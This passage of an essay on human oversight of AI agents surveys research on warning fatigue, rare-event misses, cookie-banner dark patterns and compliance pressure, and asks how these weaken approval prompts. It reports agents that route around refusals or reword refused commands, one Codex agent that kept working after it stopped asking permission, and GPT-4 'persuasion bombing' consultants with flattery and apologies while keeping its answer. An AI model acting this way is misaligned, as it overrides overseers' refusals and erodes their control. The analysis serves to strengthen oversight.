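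In research on alarms outside medicine, people also tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it is right, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. If one alarm in ten is real, they may come to answer about one in ten. This saves effort, but the alarms they answer may not be the real ones.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for the gradual decline in responses that habituation should produce. Of the six newly introduced reminders they followed, only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, showed an early peak followed by a decline. That decline was probably seasonal, because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late winter. In an earlier randomised study that they cite, however, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

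These results don't rule out habituation among the New York clinicians. The new reminders appeared in the same kind of window as the thousands each clinician already received a year, so they may have been used to it long before the study began. Security researchers have avoided this problem by showing people warnings under controlled conditions and measuring attention directly.

### How quickly people stop looking

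In an early brain-imaging study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a security warning, and fell further with each repetition. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), extended the work to a working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for half an hour a day while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 160 security warnings and 100 ordinary software screens, for three seconds each. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half rotated through four versions, which added a symbol, turned the background red, or made the warning jiggle or grow.

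Attention again fell at the second exposure. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points in an image on the first day and 7.35 by the fifth. Attention recovered overnight by only about 0.4 of a point on average, too little to make up for the previous day's loss. In the brain scans, the overnight recovery was no longer significant by the fifth day. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly but recovered no better overnight.

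The experiment also separated habituation from tiredness. Each day the researchers mixed in software screens that participants had never seen. Tired people would have paid less attention to those as well, so the researchers could subtract the effect of tiredness. They concluded that habituation is an automatic brain response rather than wilful carelessness, and that training people to try harder will therefore not be enough.

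Vance, Jenkins and colleagues also ran a field experiment, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), because rating warnings inside a scanner is very different from acting on them. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students visited an app store, installed three of the ten apps on offer on their own phones, and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had been told to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and had to pass a quiz on these rules. Students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and just over a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission.

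| Warnings | Rejected forbidden apps at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance every time | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

Students were more likely to reject a forbidden app after a break of a day or more, but the estimate was imprecise and was statistically significant only in a one-sided test.

Even in the first group, the list of permissions changed from app to app, and only the look of the warning stayed the same. Approval prompts also show a new command each time inside a familiar box, and people who are used to the box can easily miss the change. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, described in both Vance papers, participants saw the same message many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

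### Missing what is rare

Overseers who do keep looking still face the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a visual search task. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), which lists many later replications with letters, luggage scans, mammograms and photographs of skin lesions. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff.

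Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. People who seldom find a target may start to demand stronger evidence before they report one, which researchers call a shift in criterion. Their minds may also wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for rare or common targets, and supports the second explanation. Haste alone does not explain the misses, because making people respond more slowly does not reduce them.

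Wolfe and colleagues tried that remedy and several others in a later series of seven experiments. They also had people search in pairs and mixed common targets in with the rare ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), the only remedy that improved detection was giving participants short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback on whether they had answered correctly. This also made them report more targets that weren't there.

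To see what the effect could mean for approvals, suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and the overseer never refuses a harmless one. The base rate, or the share of requests the overseer should refuse, is 1%. The table uses two detection rates from Wolfe's figures, the 93% people achieved when half of the images contained a target and the 70% they achieved when 1% did. Its last row adds an overseer who approves everything without reading it.

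| Dangerous requests the overseer catches | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.7 | 52% | 99.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 97% | 99.3% |
| None | 10 | 100% | 100% |

At the lower detection rate, more than four times as many dangerous requests get through, but the overall approval rate barely changes. Someone who looked only at the approval rate could hardly tell a fairly careful overseer from one who had stopped reading. Trial runs could also mislead a company. If half the requests in a trial were dangerous, overseers might catch 93% of the dangerous ones, then only 70% in everyday use.

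It is still safer overall for dangerous requests to be rare. If 500 of the 1,000 requests were dangerous, an overseer who caught 93% of them would let 35 through, compared with 3 in the example. As agents become safer, fewer dangerous requests will get past the overseer, but the overseer will probably catch a smaller share of the dangerous requests that agents still make.

The percentages may not apply to approval prompts. A weapon in a luggage scan is visible to anyone who looks in the right place, whereas `python3 setup.py` looks the same whether the script is safe or not. Overseers may also catch fewer unsafe requests as a long coding session goes on, which the example leaves out.

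### Fewer alerts, or ranked ones

If people ignore alerts because most are useless, removing the useless ones should help. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* describes a randomised trial of this idea in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched, at different times, to software that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. With the new software, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 doses of medication, after adjustment for differences between units and patients.

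The trial counted the drugs patients received, which matters more than whether a doctor clicked "accept". However, only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. The other four went from no alerts to a few well-chosen ones, so the 12% combines the benefits of removing poor alerts and introducing good ones.

Evidence on acceptance is weaker. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that turned off irrelevant drug interaction alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Acceptance doubled, from 7% to 14%, but this could have happened without any pharmacist paying more attention. If pharmacists accept 70 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that everyone overrides, the same 70 acceptances make up 14% of the remaining 500. To show that people had become more attentive, a study would have to find that they responded better to the alerts that remained.

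Hospitals can also rank alerts by how hard they are to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital system that stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. The three levels covered different kinds of error, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, the 52,146 reminders had almost no effect on prescribing and gave staff repeated practice in dismissing alerts. Prescriptions for the wrong condition went through more often because the hospital had downgraded those alerts to reminders, so ranking helps only if the errors that most need stopping get the strongest alerts.

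### Reading the warning and approving anyway

Habituation and the low-prevalence effect explain how a developer can approve a dangerous command without noticing it, but not why a developer who has noticed the danger would give in and approve it anyway. Some doctors seem to have read the alerts they override, since they give reasons such as "no reasonable alternatives". But these reasons are unreliable evidence, because a doctor in a hurry can pick any item on the menu. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common ones, such as "will monitor", offered little insight into fatigue.

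The app store experiment shows signs of both problems. Rejecting an app took a little extra effort, because the student then had to find another one to install. Changing the warning's appearance didn't reduce that effort, so the 21-point gap between the groups after three weeks probably reflects attention. But the rejection rate also fell by 11 points among students who saw changing warnings. Some may have got used even to the variety, while others may have read the warning and decided that looking for another app was too much trouble. The students still cared about the permissions, rating their concern about the forbidden ones at 6 out of 7 on average in a survey at the end.

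## Requests that come back and refusals that take longer

Students in the app store experiment who rejected an app had to find another one to install. Designers who want people to agree can deliberately make refusing take extra work in the same way. Researchers have studied this most closely in consent banners, the website notices that ask visitors to allow cookies. Cookies are small files that sites store in visitors' browsers, and advertisers use many of them to track people across sites. European Union law requires consent for any cookie that a site does not strictly need. Utz, Degeling and colleagues report in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) that about 62% of popular European websites displayed a notice after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018.

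Like an approval prompt, a banner interrupts someone who is trying to do something else, and one click removes it. But a website usually profits when people accept, whereas the maker of an agent tool seldom gains from a particular approval. Banner experiments therefore show how much design can influence people when it is intended to.

### Dialogs that look like all the others

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users consented less often when the request was polite or the button labels presented the decision as voluntary, although social psychology suggested that a polite request would increase consent.

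Böhme and Köpsell think that politeness does help a little, but that a stronger effect hides it. People usually cannot install software without accepting a licence agreement, and the researchers suggest that years of this have taught them to accept anything similar without thinking. The more a dialog looked like a licence agreement, the more blindly users in their study accepted it. Polite wording may have made the dialog look less like one and reminded some people that they had a choice. The participants were users of a privacy tool, who had more reason than most to care about that choice.

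The habit can carry over from one system to another. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a study in which people who recognised a warning from a website they trusted were less likely to read a similar warning on a different site. A developer who has dismissed thousands of warnings may therefore bring the habit to an agent's first approval prompt.

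### Ticked boxes and hidden buttons

Utz and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. The second compared nine cookie notices, some of which listed categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with a box beside each. Among visitors who either accepted or declined every category, 0.16% accepted when the boxes started empty and 83.55% accepted when they started ticked. Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices, gave the researchers records from about 2,000 other websites, where the figures were 5.6% and 98.8%.

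A visitor who presses "Submit" just to clear the screen accepts everything if the boxes are already ticked and nothing if they are empty. The near-total refusal with empty boxes therefore reflects people's opinions no better than the 84% acceptance with ticked ones.

Other results from the same website also suggest that many visitors mainly wanted the notice gone. In the first experiment, 37.1% of visitors responded to a notice at the bottom left of the screen, where it tended to cover the text, but only 2.9% responded to a bar at the top. Of 61 people who had clicked a notice and later answered a survey, in which they could give more than one reason, 44 said they clicked because it annoyed them and only 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. But the survey drew only 110 responses, and annoyed visitors may have been more likely to answer it.

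Website owners can also make refusal slower. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the consent notices on 680 popular UK websites. Half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% let visitors reject everything in as few clicks as it took to accept everything.

Researchers gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent notices to the websites they normally visited. Each person answered 32 notices in eight designs. Moving the "reject all" button from the first page to a later one raised acceptance by 22 percentage points when the notice blocked the website (95% confidence interval 15 to 29) and by 23 points when it did not. Participants could still reject everything with a few more clicks, but 93% of their interactions ended on the first page. Most participants were young and university-educated, and many came from a computer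 science mailing list, so they probably knew better than most people where to look for the reject button.

The best recent field study is *Designing Consent* by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025). It also used a browser extension, with 563 American adults who first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension randomly chose one of six banner designs for each new site and, where it could, passed people's answers on to the real site. Every banner had an X in the corner that closed it without an answer. The table shows the results from the week of ordinary browsing, with the effect of hiding a button separated from the effect of button order.

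| What people did | All options on the banner | Change when "reject all" was hidden | Change when "accept all" was hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted all cookies | 61% | +1.7 points | −43.1 points |
| Rejected all cookies | 14% | −9.3 points | +6.5 points |
| Closed the banner with the X | 22% | +6.0 points | +32.5 points |
| Accepted some cookies | 3% | +1.6 points | +4.1 points |

Using the settings page took about four seconds longer than pressing a button on the banner. Hiding "reject all" behind that page cut refusals by about two-thirds. Changes to the banner's appearance had much less effect. Putting "accept all" at the top raised acceptance by 3.8 points, and also highlighting it made no further measurable difference.

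Most of the people who no longer rejected cookies closed the banner instead of accepting, and the 1.7-point rise in acceptance could be due to chance. On the assigned websites, acceptance rose by a clearer 6.3 points. Both figures are far below the 22 points that Nouwens and colleagues found. The banner's X button may explain part of the gap, because it let people dismiss the banner without accepting cookies or looking for the "no" button. But about 52% of participants believed that closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, whereas American websites usually treat it as acceptance.

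### Consent fatigue or a real wish to accept

Consent fatigue is the tendency to accept requests for consent unread because there are so many of them, but people also accept quickly for other reasons. In the study by Farronato and colleagues, 61% of people's answers during ordinary browsing were acceptances, even when "reject all" was just as easy to press. Asked why they had accepted cookies, 38.6% of participants mentioned trust in the website and 17.6% wanted the site to work properly. Another 21.9% had found accepting easier, which is closer to fatigue.

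Researchers can separate fatigue from preference by making it easier to refuse and seeing whether the same people still accept. By that test, most acceptances in this study did not depend on the refuse button being hidden. The test is incomplete because someone who reads neither button may press the familiar one, however easy it is to refuse.

Another way to test for fatigue is to vary how often people have to answer. Farronato and colleagues showed banners at most once every 10 minutes to some participants and at most once every 60 minutes to others. The first group saw them on 53% of the websites they visited and the second on 30%. Acceptance was 0.9 points higher in the first group, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the study found no sign of fatigue but could have missed an effect of several points. The researchers also note that the two frequencies may have been too similar to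 reveal an effect.

For every ten further websites they visited during the week, participants became about 2 points less likely to accept and 2.3 points more likely to close the banner. The researchers think people were probably losing interest in the study. Together with the results on ticked boxes, this suggests that impatient people choose the quickest way out, including accepting if the designer has made that the quickest option.

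Nouwens and colleagues showed participants a chart of their own answers and asked whether these matched their ideal settings. In the 30 ratings reported, five people agreed or strongly agreed, 11 somewhat agreed, three were neutral and 11 disagreed to some degree. Participants most often attributed a mismatch to the design of the notices, including how often they appeared, and some named consent fatigue themselves.

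The five who agreed most firmly included all four participants who had accepted every notice. These four cared little about privacy, and the paper quotes them as having accepted "to make the window go away". A yes given to end an interruption can therefore still match what a person wants, which may be good enough for a website visitor who doesn't mind cookies. But an overseer is supposed to stop the occasional bad action, and one who clicks only to clear the screen would approve that action too.

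### Asking until the answer changes

"Dark patterns" are interface designs that steer people towards choices that suit the designer. According to *Cookiescanner* (2023), Gray and colleagues sorted these designs into five strategies, including obstruction and nagging. Obstruction makes a process harder than it needs to be, as when a cookie banner hides the "reject all" button. Nagging interrupts a person's task with something else, often repeatedly. In the formula from the discussion of interrogation, obstruction raises t, the time each refusal takes, and nagging raises r, the chance that the request returns.

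*Nagging*, a page in an online collection of dark patterns, defines nagging as a minor redirection that may persist over one or more interactions and that interrupts the user with a task "not directly related to the one the user is focusing on". One of its examples, from 2018, is Spotify's private mode, which was only temporary. A setting that expires has much the same effect as a repeated request, because the user has to keep making the same choice.

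An agent's approval prompts do not quite fit this definition, since they concern the task the overseer assigned. The definition also applies whether or not the interruption is justified. But a person who has already refused something may experience another request for it as nagging, even when the request is relevant to the task.

Repeated requests are most dangerous when someone sends them in bad faith. Many organisations protect accounts with a second step, in which the account holder approves the sign-in through a notification on their phone. A thief who has the password can keep trying to sign in, and each attempt sends a new notification. Refusing one stops only that attempt. Some people eventually approve a sign-in they did not start, because they want the notifications to stop or assume the system has gone wrong.

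This could work even on people who never tire. Suppose an account holder has a 1% chance of approving any one notification by mistake (an invented figure). The chance of at least one approval in n notifications is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to about 40% for 50 notifications and 63% for 100. The account holder has to refuse every time, while the thief needs only one yes. If the notifications also wear the person down, the chance of approval rises from one to the next and the total climbs faster.

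An unexpected sign-in request should always be refused. An overseer can't apply that rule to an agent's requests, because most of them should be approved, and a request that follows a refusal may be a real improvement on the one before.

### When a refused agent takes another route

Agents usually look for another way to finish a task after the overseer refuses an action, and Salerno and colleagues describe this as part of the agents' design. Suppose the developer in the opening example had refused `python3 setup.py` because the script would overwrite a configuration file an hour before a release. The agent might next ask to run `pip install .`, which in many older projects runs the same script. If the developer refused that too, it might ask to edit the configuration file directly. The three requests look different on the screen, but to the developer they are all the same request.

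One of the 18 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," said the practitioner, who called this "pretty bizarre".

The researchers point out that an agent can continue after a refusal without breaking any rule, since it may have found an acceptable alternative. The practitioner was troubled by being unable to tell whether it had. This is one person's recollection, with no log to check it against, so it cannot show how often this happens. It does show another way refusals can lose their value. An overseer may give in because a refused request keeps coming back, or may stop refusing because the work seems to go ahead anyway.

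Salerno and colleagues trace the problem partly to the ambiguity of "deny". An overseer who stops an agent from reading a file of passwords may object only to opening that file, or may want the agent to drop any plan that needs a password. They argue that tools should let people reject either a single action or a whole approach.

Many prompts make it easier to approve repeated requests than to refuse them. The developer could approve a whole class of actions for the rest of the session with one click, or approve just the command on the screen, but could refuse only that one command, so refusing the whole class took a click for each action. The developer could also type an instruction to leave the configuration file alone, but the agent might misread it or fail to follow it, as the practitioner who used Codex complained. When the agent asks to delete files, the same practitioner asks it for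 a reason and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete them by hand. The practitioner keeps control of the action this way, but does some of the work that the agent was supposed to take over.

### Why persistence helps an agent and harms a petitioner

An agent that stopped at the first obstacle would be of little use. Packages are missing, tests fail and websites don't respond, and people use agents largely to avoid dealing with these problems themselves. Trying another approach is also often the right response to a refusal. Salerno and colleagues note that an agent may be able to complete a task without the sensitive information it first asked for. If it gave up instead, the overseer would have to work out the alternative, and refusing would take more effort.

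Unlike a missing package, a refusal expresses someone's judgement. An agent that treats it as just another obstacle will look for the easiest way around it. The agent needs the overseer's permission, and asking repeatedly puts pressure on the overseer to give it. This pressure is one-sided, because the agent can produce a new request in seconds and doesn't get tired, while the overseer has to read and judge each one.

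A persistent agent that finds its own alternatives makes each refusal easier, because the overseer doesn't have to suggest them, but it also makes another request more likely. The overseer is better off if the new request deals with the objection. For example, the agent could offer to run the setup script on a copy of the project, which would leave the real configuration file unchanged. Asking to run `pip install .` instead would only reword the refused request.

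A conventional prompt leaves out the information needed to tell the two apart. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related problem, in which an agent's next step looks harmless but would break a restriction the user set earlier. In the paper's main example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoices.

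The researchers divided 80 volunteers equally among four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
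| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the fall from 55.0% to 32.5% suggests that people approve many unsafe requests because the prompt omits what happened earlier. An earlier refusal is the same kind of missing information. If a prompt showed that the overseer had refused a similar action five minutes before, and why, fewer people might approve the reworded version by accident.

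The experiment did not test refused requests, and it lasted only about 20 minutes. The better prompts took at least twice as long to answer as the short description, and volunteers rated them as more demanding. Someone who had to answer forty of them in an afternoon might stop reading them. A reminder would also do little for an overseer who remembers the refusal but approves the new request because they expect the requests to keep coming.

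### What repeated approvals are worth as evidence

Habit, fatigue and deadlines can all mislead a permission system that learns from past approvals, and so can the design of the request. When Farronato and colleagues looked only at banners with a neutral design, 30.8% of participants gave different answers on different websites. When they included all six designs, 68.9% did. A system that learned from such answers would partly be learning about the banner. (Some of the increase may come from counting more banners per person.)

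An approval is good evidence that someone finds an action acceptable only if they would probably have refused it had they found it unacceptable. Suppose a permission system initially assigns a 50% probability to an overseer wanting the agent to install packages. An overseer who wants this always approves, but one who doesn't may also approve, with a probability that depends on how worn down they are. The numbers below are invented.

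| Overseer | Chance of approving an unwanted installation | Approvals observed | Resulting probability that the overseer wants installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 10% | 1 | 91% |
| Worn down | 90% | 1 | 53% |
| Worn down | 90% | 10 | 74% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. The probability is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 91%, for one approval from an attentive person and 1 / (1 + 0.9¹⁰), or 74%, for ten from a worn-down person, so the single approval is better evidence. Even 74% is too high, because the calculation treats the ten approvals as separate decisions. Someone who stopped reading after the third request has made no decision since, so their later clicks add almost no evidence.

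Refusals are more informative under these conditions because people must do extra work to refuse. In the study by Nouwens and colleagues, one participant rejected every notice, however many clicks it took, and said they would make an exception only when they wanted a feature that needed the data. If an overseer approves thirty requests and then refuses one, a system that learns from the majority will treat the refusal as an anomaly, although it may be the only answer the overseer thought about.

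## The discomfort of refusing, and AI systems that argue back

Refusing a person is harder than rejecting all of a website's cookies, which takes extra clicks but offends nobody. A refusal can imply that the request was improper or that the person who made it can't be trusted, and people often agree to things they would rather not do to avoid that awkwardness. AI agents can now discuss the actions they propose, so overseers might feel some of the same reluctance to refuse them.

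### Handing over an unlocked phone

Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns measured this pressure in two laboratory experiments published in 2019. They were interested in American police searches, where officers often rely on a person's consent and courts then ask whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse.

In the first experiment, 103 students came to a laboratory, where the experimenter, a fellow undergraduate in ordinary clothes, asked them to unlock their phones and hand them over. The experimenter would then take the phone out of the room "to check for some things". Another 100 students sat in the same laboratory and only imagined the request. Of the 103 students who were actually asked, 100 handed over their phones, and only two voiced any unease or objection. Of those who imagined it, 28% thought they would comply and 14% thought a reasonable person would.

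The second experiment repeated this with a new group. Half of the students also heard that they had the right to refuse, and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment.

| What the experimenter said about refusing | Handed over the phone | Predicted that they would |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 12% |
| They could refuse without penalty | 83% | 30% |

Of the students who heard the information, 81% knew they could refuse and still be paid, compared with 30% of the others. But those who heard it did not feel significantly freer to refuse, and the seven-point drop in compliance could be due to chance. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. A "no" button on an approval prompt also shows overseers that they can refuse, but it may do equally little for someone who finds refusing unpleasant.

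Handing over a phone does not prove that a student gave in, because some may not have minded. Of the 91 students in the second experiment who handed over an unlocked phone, 17 said afterwards that a reasonable person would have refused. They are the clearest cases of people giving in to a request they thought they should have refused. The other 74 thought a reasonable person would have complied, although some may have come to think so because they had just complied themselves.

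Sommers and Bohns offer three possible explanations for the high compliance, but can't tell from their data which is right. The students may have deferred to the experimenter's authority, or they may have given in to avoid the embarrassment of refusing. They may also have complied without thinking, because the request sounded like an ordinary favour with a reason attached. In a well-known study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people waiting for a photocopier let someone go first about as often when the reason was empty ("because I have to make copies") as when it was real. An AI agent that gives a reason with every request could win approval through the same habit, even when the reason explains nothing.

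People can also underestimate how often others will agree to a request. In six months of 2006, Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and all but three agreed. When Sommers and Bohns offered 99 people a bonus for guessing the number, the average guess was 65%. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) later tested whether the error persists with other kinds of search and other groups of people, and again a bonus did not make the guesses accurate. Managers who design an approval process, and investigators who read its log after an accident, also only imagine being asked, so they will probably overestimate how easily the overseer could have said no.

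### Polite conversations and unanimous verdicts

People also hide smaller wishes from each other, such as the wish to stop talking. *Do conversations end when people want them to* (Mastroianni, Gilbert and Wilson, 2021) reports on 932 conversations. Most of the data came from an online survey in which 806 people answered questions about a conversation with someone close to them (Loughborough University). The researchers also had 252 strangers talk in pairs in a laboratory and say afterwards when they had wanted to finish (Harvard Gazette, 2021).

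Only about 2% of conversations ended when both people wanted them to. Not all of the rest included someone who wanted to leave, since many people had wanted to talk for longer. In his summary of *Do Conversations End When People Want Them To?*, Mastroianni stresses that two people almost never want to talk for the same length of time and are very bad at guessing when the other wants to go. An article in The Conversation (2021), a website where academics write about research, describes the mismatch as a sign of cooperation, since each person waits for cues that let both leave without giving offence.

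The study shows that someone's willingness to carry on is poor evidence of what they want. An overseer who answers every request quickly and politely may have wanted to stop an hour ago. The study does not show people giving way on a matter of substance, because nobody in it had to approve anything.

Jurors can yield even when much more is at stake. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) used a survey that asked nearly 3,500 jurors in felony (serious crime) cases what verdict they would have given as "a one-person jury". More than a third would have voted against their own jury's decision. Only about 6% of criminal juries hang (fail to reach a verdict), so many of these jurors must have gone along with a verdict they privately rejected.

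A juror who holds out faces another round of discussion, much like an overseer whose refusal brings the request back. The juror also keeps eleven other people from going home. But jurors can yield for better reasons than weariness, since someone who finds that almost everyone else read the evidence differently may sensibly doubt their own reading, and still give their original view in the survey. The figure therefore shows how often a formal vote can differ from a private opinion, but not how often weariness caused the difference.

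### What changes when a machine asks

In all three settings, the people involved were usually in the same room, which seems to add much of the pressure. Sommers and Bohns cite studies in which people complied less often with requests made by email or flyer. They also cite Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter ordered ordinary people to give a protesting stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Fewer people obeyed when the orders came by telephone.

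An approval prompt is more like the email or the flyer than the experimenter in the doorway, because it is text on a screen and no one watches the overseer read it. But unlike a flyer, an AI system can answer each objection with a new argument.

The best-known study of this is *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a working paper by Steven Randazzo, Akshita Joshi, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes the study, in which 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group used OpenAI's GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers had picked a problem that GPT-4 could not handle reliably, so a consultant who simply took its advice risked being wrong.

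The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies. Consultants checked its recommendation by verifying facts, pointing out inconsistencies and proposing alternatives. The replies to these challenges usually supported the original answer, and they grew more forceful in three steps:

1. At first GPT-4 produced more statistics and analysis in favour of its recommendation, much of which nobody had asked for.
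2. When a consultant pressed further, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and promises of greater effort and openness. The recommendation stayed the same.
3. If the questions continued, the replies combined a wider range of tactics, and the exchange came to resemble a sales pitch.

The researchers named this pattern "persuasion bombing". They identified 14 tactics and grouped them under Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility (ethos) included apologising for an error while treating it as minor. In one reply GPT-4 blamed the consultant, writing "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Appeals to logic (logos) included precise-looking figures and comparisons that favoured the first answer. Appeals to emotion (pathos) included praise for the consultant's judgement and frequent use of "we".

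The second step is the most misleading for someone checking the model's work, because an apology normally signals a change of position. Here the model apologized to the consultant and then made the same recommendation with a stronger defense.

### Seventy-two consultants, or 244?

Accounts of the study give different figures for its size, apparently because they count different things. Walsh gives 72 consultants and describes them as people who tried to validate the model's output. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells AI training to lawyers, gives 244 consultants and 132 "validation attempts". In *3 ways to use AI*, Walsh also describes a companion study by much the same team, in which 244 consultants worked on the same kind of investment problem with GPT-4. Most likely, 244 people did the task and 72 of them challenged the model a total of 132 times, or slightly less than twice each on average.

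If so, fewer than a third of the consultants challenged GPT-4 at all, and the claims about escalation rest on 132 challenges rather than on the thousands of logged prompts. With fewer than two challenges per person on average, most consultants can't have refused the model many times in a row.

The companion study gives a rough idea of how different ways of working turned out. The researchers sorted the 244 consultants into three groups:

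| How the consultants worked | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Went back and forth with GPT-4 throughout, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes resisting it | 60% | Less accurate than those who asked specific questions, but wrote equally persuasive memos |
| Asked specific questions and kept control of the analysis | 14% | Most accurate recommendations |
| Handed over nearly the whole task | 27% | Less accurate than those who asked specific questions, and wrote the least persuasive memos |

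The consultants who argued most with the model did not get the best answers. This fits the idea that its arguments persuaded some of them. But the consultants chose how to work, and those who asked narrow questions were relying on their own expertise, which alone may explain why they were more accurate.

### Persuaded, or worn down

Randazzo told Walsh that a person in such an exchange may be persuaded "or just simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. Only the person who is beaten down would be giving in. If the extra statistics convince a consultant, that is closer to automation bias.

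The study shows the model's tactics much more clearly than it shows either of these effects on people. The logs record what GPT-4 wrote after each challenge, but not whether consultants who stopped objecting had changed their minds, run out of patience or decided to check the figures elsewhere. The publisher's summary of *Validating LLM Output?*, the researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, is suitably cautious in describing the unrequested data as something that "could overwhelm" users.

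Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, raised several objections in a short comment on his website. He finds the Greek categories dated, but researchers still use them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), for instance, sorts arguments into the same three kinds in a test of eight models, including GPT-5.5. The age of the categories also doesn't affect whether GPT-4's replies became more forceful.

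Downes also doubts that the business problem had a correct answer, and says that a student might defend an answer against a professor too. The researchers scored each memo on whether it recommended the brand they considered correct. But if an experienced strategist could reasonably have chosen another brand, some of what the researchers call persuasion bombing was the AI defending a reasonable position.

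His best objection is that many of the consultants' challenges were requests for clarification or justification, so the model justified its answers. A language model imitates how people respond, and people who are asked to validate an answer usually try to support it. This makes the behaviour less sinister, but it is just as much of a problem for oversight. An overseer who asks an agent "Why do you need to run this?" will get the case for running it rather than the impartial assessment they need.

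Downes also points out that GPT-4 was about three years old when the article appeared, which is a long time in this field.

### How well AI arguments work on people

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that measured what people did after an AI system had argued with them. Online participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and were rewarded for accuracy. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

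| Persuader was steering towards | Quiz takers followed Claude | Quiz takers followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Both combined | 67.5% | 59.9% |

These percentages include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway, so they overstate how many people the persuaders convinced. The comparison between Claude and the human persuaders is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. Claude's advantage was largest when it argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have persuaded people by expressing more conviction than the humans did.

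Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, but the human persuaders' influence did not. The researchers think quiz takers learned that the AI was unreliable. If its arguments had worked by wearing people down, more people would probably have followed it towards the end. But the quiz was unlikely to wear anyone down, because quiz takers could pick the other answer and move on, and rejected answers never came up again. So although the experiment shows that an AI system can persuade people, it doesn't settle whether one can exhaust them.

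People don't necessarily find it unpleasant to argue with an AI system, either. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants discussed politics with a model trying to change their views. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The conversations also changed people's views substantially more than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model did. An agent that can discuss its requests may therefore be more persuasive than a fixed prompt, even when the overseer feels no pressure to end the exchange.

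### Models that give way too easily

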